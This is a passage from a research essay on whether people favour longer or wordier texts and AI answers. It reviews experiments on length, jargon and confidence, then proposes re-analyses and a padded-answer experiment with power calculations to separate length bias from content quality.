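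Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tried to lengthen explanations without improving them. Earlier work had found that people prefer explanations of psychological findings that mention the brain, even when the mention is irrelevant. Those explanations were also longer, so Weisberg and colleagues varied length and neuroscience separately. They added superfluous wording about psychology to the explanations without neuroscience and trimmed the ones with it. Students and online workers (381 by the counts in the method section, 322 in the abstract) rated explanations of four findings from −3 (very unsatisfying) to +3 (very satisfying).

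Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. This gap of 0.22 points is about an eighth of a standard deviation, and less than a third of the 0.71-point gap between good explanations and circular ones that restated the finding. Length made almost no difference for two of the four findings, and only women rated the long versions higher, which the researchers had not expected and could not explain. The result supports a slight general preference for length, but because it covers only four findings, it is weak evidence about other kinds of explanation.

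Longer AI explanations can also make people more certain that an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers to exam and trivia questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers balanced these styles across the questions, so answers with long explanations were no more likely to be correct.

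Participants were more confident after long explanations than after short ones. The data were 25 times as probable if length had an effect as if it had none (a Bayes factor of 25). The explanations did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, they would have been more confident in the correct one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, compared with 50% by guessing. The difference between 54% and 57% could easily be due to chance.

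Unlike the padding in the peer-review experiment, the long explanations contained reasoning, but few participants had the knowledge to check it. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Such readers may be unable to tell useful reasoning from plausible filler. The explanations also differed in length by only about 40 to 80 words, so length can influence people even when answers are as short as the Alpaca ones.

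### Long words and varied words

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) surveyed 110 Stanford students, and 86.4% admitted to having used complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He tested whether this works by changing the words of a text while keeping its meaning.

Oppenheimer asked 71 students to each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature and decide whether to admit the applicant. He had replaced every noun, verb and adjective in some excerpts with the longest synonym in a thesaurus, and every third such word in others. On a scale from −7 (certain rejection) to +7 (certain admission), the original excerpts averaged 0.67, the partly altered ones −0.17 and the fully altered ones −2.1.

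Automatic replacement can produce awkward sentences, which might explain the low ratings. Oppenheimer therefore also replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. The 85 students rated the simplified version's author as more intelligent (4.80 against 4.26 on a seven-point scale), whereas ratings should have fallen if replacement itself were the cause. In another experiment, 39 students rated a Descartes passage's author as more intelligent after reading the simpler of two published translations.

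Oppenheimer's evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports the results for the applications and the translations as statistically significant at the 5% level, but the published test statistics correspond to p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06. The result for the sociology abstract is almost exactly at the threshold. Still, all three results point the same way, as does the dislike of jargon that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Weisberg and colleagues found that technical terms neither helped nor harmed an explanation. Irrelevant neuroscience made explanations more satisfying whether it mentioned "brain scans" or "fMRI scans".

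These experiments, like those on words that chatbots overuse, tested particular kinds of words rather than variety. People could therefore prefer varied vocabulary, as in the French votes, and still dislike needlessly long words.

Research on essays is more relevant to the question but does not settle it. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite a review in which higher-rated essays typically contained more sophisticated words, and other research in which features of vocabulary influenced teachers' marks even for separate criteria such as grammar. But an essay can use sophisticated words without using a wide variety of them. The review also leaves out length, which it calls probably the strongest predictor of writing quality. Stronger students may write longer essays with richer vocabulary, so these findings do not show that markers would reward the more varied of two equally long essays.

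### Why length might seem like quality

Psychology offers three main explanations for a preference for length, and they differ in what they predict about experts and about obvious padding.

One possible reason people favour longer text is that they take length as a sign of effort or knowledge. Three pages of comments on a paper suggest that the reviewer has read it, and a long explanation of a collision suggests that the writer knows some physics. If so, experts should rely less on length, because they can judge the writer's knowledge from the content. Padding should also stop working once readers recognise it, since repeating a sentence takes neither effort nor knowledge.

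Another explanation is that readers may not be paying close attention. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people weigh the arguments in a text when they are motivated and able to, and otherwise rely on simple cues such as the number of arguments. Steyvers and colleagues cite this work to explain why long explanations raised confidence. On this account, expertise helps only if the expert reads carefully, and even crude padding can persuade someone who skims.

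A preference for length can also be a reasonable inference. Suppose the longer of two answers is better in 60% of cases, which gives it odds of 1.5 to 1. A reader who can't judge the content does best by choosing the longer answer every time. An expert may find evidence in the text that is four times as likely to appear if the shorter answer is better. The odds for the longer answer then fall to 1.5/4, or 0.375 to 1, which is a probability of 27%, so the expert should choose the shorter one. Padding should again lose its effect when readers recognise it, because they know the extra length doesn't indicate quality. But experts may rely on length more than novices do if they have learned from experience that it is informative.

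| Explanation | Experts | Obvious padding |
|---|---|---|
| Length signals effort or knowledge | Less affected | No benefit |
| Inattentive readers use shortcuts | Less affected, but only if they read carefully | Can still work on readers who skim |
| Length is usually a valid signal | Less affected if they can judge the content, but possibly more if length is informative in their field | No benefit |

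Readers who infer quality from length can still show length bias even though the inference is reasonable, because it is right on average but wrong when the text is padded.

The evidence on experts is mixed. In an earlier experiment, whose abstract The New Atlantis magazine reprints, adding irrelevant neuroscience to explanations raised the ratings from the two non-expert groups but not from the experts. The peer-review evaluators were also experts, yet they scored padded reviews higher. Inattention is the simplest explanation, since the padding was crude and nothing depended on the scores. However, Goldberg and colleagues did not measure how carefully the evaluators read, and those who had not worked on the paper under review may have struggled to judge the review.

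Evidence from essay scoring fits better with the idea that length is a learned signal of quality. Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons in which experienced raters' scores were slightly more closely related to length than novices' were. They also point out that length is a better indicator of quality in a timed essay than in an email, which readers expect to be brief. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were not clearly better at recognising correct answers, but they did not test whether length influenced these people less.

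Oppenheimer's work on legibility suggests that readers may overcorrect when they notice an irrelevant feature. An unusual, hard-to-read font lowered students' ratings of an author's intelligence. But when the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, the ratings went up, apparently because students overcorrected for the problem. The toner experiment had only 27 participants and did not concern length. If readers treat padding in the same way, though, a long answer could lose more from obvious filler than it gains from looking thorough.

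### From single texts to pairs of AI answers

The peer-review experiment is the strongest evidence that people can have a true length bias, because the extra text was nearly worthless and readers were randomly assigned to see it. The lawyers' length reversal does not isolate the bias, because the regenerated documents may have contained new analysis. The experiment's result should apply best to AI evaluation when the answer is long, the reader has little reason to study it closely, and the padding leaves the original text intact.

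Some reasons for trusting long text should matter less with AI. A chatbot can write 500 words about as easily as 50, so readers who know this have no reason to take length as a sign of effort. They may still take it as a sign of knowledge. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues knew that an AI had written the explanations, but they still became more confident when the explanations were longer.

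A larger obstacle is that the people who judged the reviews, the explanations and Oppenheimer's texts each saw only one version, and a preference for length may be stronger or weaker when people see two versions together. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people tended to choose the shorter of two versions. This need not contradict the peer-review result, because GPT-4o had rewritten the answers to change their length, whereas the padded reviews still contained the original sentences.

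Irrelevant material can sway people even when they see both texts. In another experiment by Weisberg and colleagues, about 260 people compared a good explanation with a circular one and either chose the better one or called them equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain, but only 51.7% of the time when the circular one did. Empty sentences might mislead raters in a similar way, though a reference to the brain sounds scientific and most padding doesn't.

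It is therefore plausible that raters slightly favour padded AI answers, especially on subjects they can't check. The slope of 0.12 per 100 words is a rough guide to how large this bias could be, but it is too uncertain to use as a correction because it comes from ten reviews in one field and from texts that differed by hundreds of words.

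## How can the explanations be tested against each other?

Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one part of a study at a time and measuring how strongly raters' preferences depend on length. Existing data allow two partial tests, but a new experiment with padded answers would be needed to show whether people prefer longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. The hardest part would be producing pairs of answers that differ only in length.

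### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what should happen to the length slope if each explanation alone accounted for the bias. "Same" means the slope doesn't change.

| Explanation | Only the task changes | Only the pairs change | Only the raters change | Only the instructions change | Only the form of the question changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers applied findings about AI judges to people | Near zero for people | Near zero for people | Positive for AI judges, near zero for people | Near zero for people | Near zero for people |
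| Longer answers contain more useful content | Steeper where detail helps | Zero for padding, positive for useful additions | Steeper for raters who notice quality | Steeper if raters are to reward completeness | Little change |
| Better models write longer answers | Little change | Lower in same-model pairs | Steeper for raters who notice quality | Little change | Little change |
| Some studies use answers of similar length | Same | Same, but with a larger margin of error | Same | Same | Same |
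| Only some raters favour length | Same | Same | Differs between groups | Same | Same |
| Instructions create or remove the preference | Same | Same | Same | Lower after a warning against needless length | Same |
| Seeing two answers together changes the preference | Same | Same | Same | Same | Differs between joint and separate judging |
| People have a general length bias | Positive | Positive, even for padding | Positive in every group | Positive, perhaps lower after a warning | Positive |

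A preference for useful content and a general length bias can both lead raters to choose longer answers more often, in nearly every task and group of raters. Finding this pattern in ten more datasets of ordinary answers would therefore do little to settle the dispute. The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to change the pairs of answers that raters compare.

Several explanations could also be partly true, so an experiment has to measure how much each part of the setup contributes.

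### Cutting a large dataset down to short same-model pairs

The Alpaca pairs were short and came from one model. To test whether these two features explain the null result of Bansal and colleagues, a researcher could take a large human dataset in which longer answers tend to win and make it resemble theirs. The dataset would need to record which model wrote each answer and include both same-model and mixed pairs. The researcher would then:

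1. Estimate the length slope in all pairs.
2. Estimate it in pairs where both answers have at most 95 words, roughly the Alpaca limit.
3. Estimate it in same-model pairs of any length.
4. Estimate it in pairs that are both short and from one model.
5. Draw random samples from the full dataset, each as large as the group in step 4, to see how often the association disappears simply because there are fewer pairs.

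| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The slope is similar in all groups, but too imprecise in short pairs to distinguish from zero | A narrow range of lengths could have hidden the same preference in the Alpaca data |
| The slope is lower in same-model pairs, whatever their length | Much of the association comes from better models writing longer answers |
| The slope is lower in short pairs, whichever models wrote them | Extra words matter less in short answers, or in answers to the prompts that produce them |
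| The slope is clearly positive in short same-model pairs | These two features do not explain the null result, which leaves the raters, the instructions, cut-off answers or chance |

The test needs many short pairs. If their length differences have a standard deviation of 30 words, it takes about 8,700 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true slope of 0.2 per 100 words (80% power). With only 500 pairs, the test would usually fail to detect the association even if the raters' preference had not changed.

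The researcher also has to select pairs without looking at which answer won, because a filter that depends on the winner can create an association between length and preference. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which builds tests of several biases in AI judges, uses pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large human dataset. For biases other than length, it keeps only pairs in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one. If one answer were more than twice as long as the other in 200 pairs, and raters chose the longer answer in half of them, this rule, applied literally, would remove the 100 pairs in which the longer answer lost and keep the 100 in which it won. Limiting the ratio of the longer answer to the shorter one, whichever won, would avoid this problem.

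Narrow questions also tend to get short answers, so selecting data by length changes the mix of tasks. Comparing short and long pairs within one type of prompt would reduce this problem, but it would not reproduce the unfinished answers in the Alpaca data, because naturally short answers are usually complete.

### Re-analysing the Alpaca choices

Bansal and colleagues say that their data are public. Instead of comparing average lengths, a researcher could use the two answers in each pair to predict each worker's choice:

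logit P(A chosen) = b·(difference in words) + v·(difference in unique words) + c·(difference in score) + k·(difference in cut-off) + pair effect

Because the equation includes length, v measures whether more varied vocabulary helped when word counts were equal. The cut-off term records whether only one of the answers stops at the 128-token limit. The pair effect accounts for four workers judging the same two answers. The researcher should also use a version of the model that includes ties, because discarding them loses information about pairs that workers found equally good.

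These data are unusually useful because the score comes from different workers than the choices do, so it measures quality independently. But the score is noisy. One worker's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average, nearly as much as the typical gap between the two answers in a pair. Some of the effect of quality would therefore remain in b.

The results could point in several directions:

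- If the margin of error for b includes both zero and 0.2 per 100 words, the null result does not conflict with a modest preference. This is the most likely outcome, given the margin of error calculated earlier for the average gap.
- If b is close to zero and the margin excludes 0.2, these workers probably cared less about length than raters elsewhere, and their instructions or the choice of workers would deserve more attention.
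- If b becomes positive once the equation accounts for cut-off answers, the length limit hid a preference.
- If the files identify workers and their slopes differ widely, the average says little about people in general.

The same regression would be much more precise for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which judged 46,500 pairs. With about 47% ties and a standard deviation of 30 words, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.08 per 100 words, or somewhat more because many pairs share an answer. The result could show how this AI judge responded to Alpaca's answers, but not how people did.

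### An experiment that separates length from content

A decisive experiment would show raters different versions of an answer to the same prompt. For the wine stain question, the original would be the two-sentence answer. A padded version would add four empty sentences, an enriched version would add four useful sentences with the same total word count, and a shortened version would leave out the instruction to wash the shirt.

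| Comparison | What differs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Padded against original | Length | Length bias |
| Enriched against padded | Content | The value of useful additions |
| Enriched against original | Length and content | The ordinary length association |
| Original against shortened | Length and content | The cost of leaving something out |

The first three comparisons also provide a consistency check. Suppose raters choose the padded version over the original 55% of the time and the enriched version over the padded one 60% of the time. In log-odds, these preferences are 0.20 and 0.41. If the effects of length and content add in log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model, raters should choose the enriched version over the original about 65% of the time (log-odds of 0.61). A much higher or lower figure would mean that the value of extra content depends on how much text surrounds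 it.

To find out what strengthens or weakens the bias, researchers would cross the versions with four other factors:

| Factor | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Task | Factual lookup or explanation |
| Rater pool | Crowd workers or experts |
| Instructions | No mention of length, or a warning against needless length |
| Form of the question | Choosing between two answers, or scoring one at a time |

Crossing the four factors gives 16 combinations. Each judgment provides evidence about all four, and researchers can see whether, for example, a warning helps crowd workers more than experts.

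Each rater should receive only one version of the instructions, because someone who has read a warning about padding cannot forget it. Researchers can randomly assign the instructions and the form of the question, but not expertise. The comparison between experts and crowd workers would therefore be weaker, since the two groups may also differ in pay, age or patience. To compare scores with choices, researchers could calculate how often a padded answer outscores the original, using a statistical model that accounts for ties and for differences in how strict raters are.

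The closest existing experiment is by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who lengthened and shortened answers but did not make separate padded and enriched versions. They told participants they would accept only submissions with detailed, careful explanations. Having to justify a choice may make people read more closely and notice padding, so a new experiment should leave out this requirement for at least some raters.

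Including a few truncated answers would show whether raters are reading at all. *Judging the Judges* combines truncated answers with expanded ones when testing AI judges. Raters who simply favour length and raters who favour quality, whether human or AI, should both prefer a complete answer to a truncated one, but only those who favour length should prefer an answer that has been made longer without being improved.

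### Varying vocabulary without varying length

The experiment would need another set of versions to test vocabulary. Researchers could write each answer at two lengths and, at each length, with more or less varied wording:

| | Less varied wording | More varied wording |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | A | B |
| 200 words | C | D |

Comparing A with B, or C with D, tests the effect of variety at a fixed length. Comparing A with C, or B with D, tests the effect of length at a fixed level of variety, provided that the extra 100 words are padding. Variety should be measured with a metric such as MTLD, which depends much less on length than a count of unique words does.

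Researchers could create the more varied version by replacing repeated words with synonyms. The synonyms should be about as common and as long as the words they replace, since people in several experiments disliked jargon or needlessly long words. Replacing words can make a text less clear. If instructions for washing a shirt call the same product "detergent", "cleaner" and "soap", the reader may wonder whether to buy three products. People other than the raters should therefore check that both versions are equally clear before the raters compare them.

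### The model and the coefficients that matter

A mixed-effects model estimates an average effect and how much it varies between raters and prompts. For direct comparisons, it could take this form:

logit P(rater i chooses A for prompt j) = a + (b + uᵢ + wⱼ)·ΔL + c·ΔQ + v·ΔV + ΔL·(t·T + r·R + s·S)

- ΔL is how much longer A is than B, in hundreds of words.
- ΔQ is 1 if only A has the useful additions, −1 if only B has them, and 0 otherwise.
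- ΔV is the difference in MTLD.
- T, R and S stand for the task, rater pool and instructions. Each is −½ in one condition and +½ in the other.
- uᵢ and wⱼ are random slopes, which show how far rater i and prompt j depart from the average length slope. Their standard deviations are τ for raters, as before, and ω for prompts.
- a allows for a habit of choosing the answer that appears first.

Separate scores need a matching model for ratings. The difference between the length effects in the two models shows how much the form of the question contributes to the effect. The full model should also let c vary between conditions. Otherwise, a difference in how much raters value useful content could look like a difference in length bias.

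The main coefficient is b, the average slope for length after accounting for useful content. It can show whether the bias is general or an artefact only if its margin of error is narrow and the slopes within the separate conditions are close to it.

The coefficients t, r and s measure how much the bias depends on the setup. For example, if b is 0.2 and s is −0.4 for the warning, the slope is 0.4 without the warning and zero with it, so 0.2 is only the average bias. The rater spread τ shows whether most people share the bias, and v measures the effect of vocabulary diversity separately.

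### How many judgments the experiment needs

Suppose that padding an answer by 100 words raises its share of choices from 50% to 55%, which corresponds to a slope of 0.2. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent judgments required is

n = (1.96·√(0.5·0.5) + 0.84·√(0.55·0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

Detecting a smaller bias requires many more judgments. The peer-review experiment implied a slope of about 0.12 per 100 words, so a version padded with 100 words would win only 53% of the time, and detecting this would take about 2,200 independent judgments. Researchers could add more padding instead, but raters might then notice it more easily.

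Judgments by the same person are not independent, because someone who likes long answers will tend to choose them repeatedly. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike one rater's choices are. If each rater makes m judgments, the required total grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With 20 judgments per rater and ρ = 0.05, this factor is 1.95, and the total rises to about 1,500. For answers that differ by 100 words, this value of ρ corresponds to a rater spread τ of about 0.45 (ρ ≈ τ²/4). The table shows how the total depends on the number of judgments per rater:

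| Judgments per rater | Total judgments | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 780 | 780 |
| 5 | 940 | 188 |
| 20 | 1,530 | 76 |
| 100 | 4,660 | 47 |

With ρ = 0.05, one rater's judgments count as at most 1/ρ = 20 independent ones, however many the rater makes. Thirteen raters, the number who compared the Alpaca pairs, could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 260 independent judgments, a third of what a padding experiment needs.

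Comparing conditions takes more data, since both percentages are uncertain. To detect a difference between 50% in one condition and 55% in another, researchers need about 1,560 independent judgments in each. If each rater makes 20 judgments and each condition has different raters, they need about 3,050 in each, or 6,100 in total. In a crossed design, the same 6,100 judgments can test several factors. But testing whether one factor changes the effect of another by five points takes about four times as many.

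This is affordable with crowd workers. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants $1 per submission, so 6,100 judgments would cost about $6,100. Experts cost more. The lawyers recruited by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and the researchers valued the time of most of them at $125 an hour. At that pace and rate, half of the 6,100 judgments would cost about $12,000 if the answers took as long to read as the legal documents.

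The experiment also needs many prompts, because adding raters does not reduce the error that comes from differences between prompts. If the length slope varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.4, the average over ten prompts has a standard error of 0.13 from this source alone, which is too large to detect a slope of 0.2 reliably. With 100 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.04.

A non-significant result would not be enough to show that the bias is an artefact. Researchers should decide in advance how small a preference they would treat as negligible. For example, showing that people choose the padded answer between 48% and 52% of the time would require a margin of error of at most two points. That takes about 2,400 independent judgments, even if the observed share is exactly 50%.

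### Rewriting changes more than length

The main threat to the experiment is that a model asked to lengthen an answer may also correct its grammar, add facts or make it clumsier. Raters could then respond to these changes instead of the length.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a remedy, which they developed for reward models. RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Instead of comparing an original text with its rewrite, it compares the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite:

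1. Take an original answer and have a model make it longer.
2. Have the model make the longer answer shorter again.
3. Compare the longer version with the new shorter one, and ignore the original.

Both versions have now been through the model, so changes it always makes, such as correcting typos, should affect both equally and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not change its score. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. In one example, a reward model gave the original −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, so starting with a vowel seemed to lower the score by two points. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. When it rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives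 the correct effect of zero.

They also tested length, using a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative and whose scores should not depend on length. They selected reviews so that longer ones were increasingly likely to be positive. A simple comparison of long and short reviews then made length appear to affect the scores, while RATE's estimate of the effect stayed near zero. On actual reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from simple comparisons. They suggest that much of the length bias reported in reward models may come from using simple comparisons, a finding that does not directly address bias in human raters.

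RATE assumes that the side effects of rewriting do not depend on its direction, and that their influence on the judgment does not depend on the feature under study. The first assumption is doubtful for length. Lengthening may add facts or awkward phrases, as in the exercise example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used RATE to make their pairs. Shortening may remove them, so these changes do not cancel out.

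A better experiment would combine RATE with other safeguards. The model could shorten the answer first and then lengthen it for half the prompts, and do the reverse for the rest. If raters responded differently to the two orders, the rewriting process or the starting text would matter as well as the final length. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to texts that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it, which is a reason to test both directions.

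People other than the raters should also list the facts in each version and check its clarity. The researchers could then discard padded pairs that differ in facts or clarity before collecting any choices. For some prompts, they could write the padding by hand and leave the original sentences intact, as in the peer-review experiment. If raters favoured both kinds of padding, it would be hard to attribute the result to GPT-4o's style.

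### Why combining existing studies is not enough

A meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, would cost far less than a new experiment. It could estimate the average association between length and preference and show how much that association varies across studies. But it could not explain the variation, because the studies differ in many ways at once.

Suppose that a researcher tries to explain each study's slope by its task and rater pool:

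slope in study k = b + t·Tₖ + r·Rₖ + error

Here T is 1 for specialist tasks and 0 for general ones, and R is 1 for experts and 0 for crowd workers. If every specialist task has expert raters and every general task has crowd workers, T and R are always equal, and only the sum t + r can be estimated. A difference of 0.3 in the slope could come entirely from the task, entirely from the raters, or from any mixture of the two. Another 100 studies with the same pattern would make the estimate of the sum more precise but would not separate t from r.

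The real studies have much the same problem. The legal study combined experts with long documents, while the Alpaca study combined crowd workers with short answers. Even comparisons within one dataset can mix several factors. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer most often in Hindi, including 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. But the raters and the wording of the answers also changed with the language, so the figure does not show that Hindi speakers have a stronger length bias.

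Most of the studies also measure b + c·d, and nobody has measured how d differs between them. Averaging the results would not remove c·d.

A meta-analysis would be more informative if it combined only differences found within a study, such as the weaker length association for factual lookups on the search site, but too few studies currently vary the same factor. If several research groups ran the padding experiment with the same prompts and versions but different pools of raters, their combined results could show how widely the bias holds across those pools.
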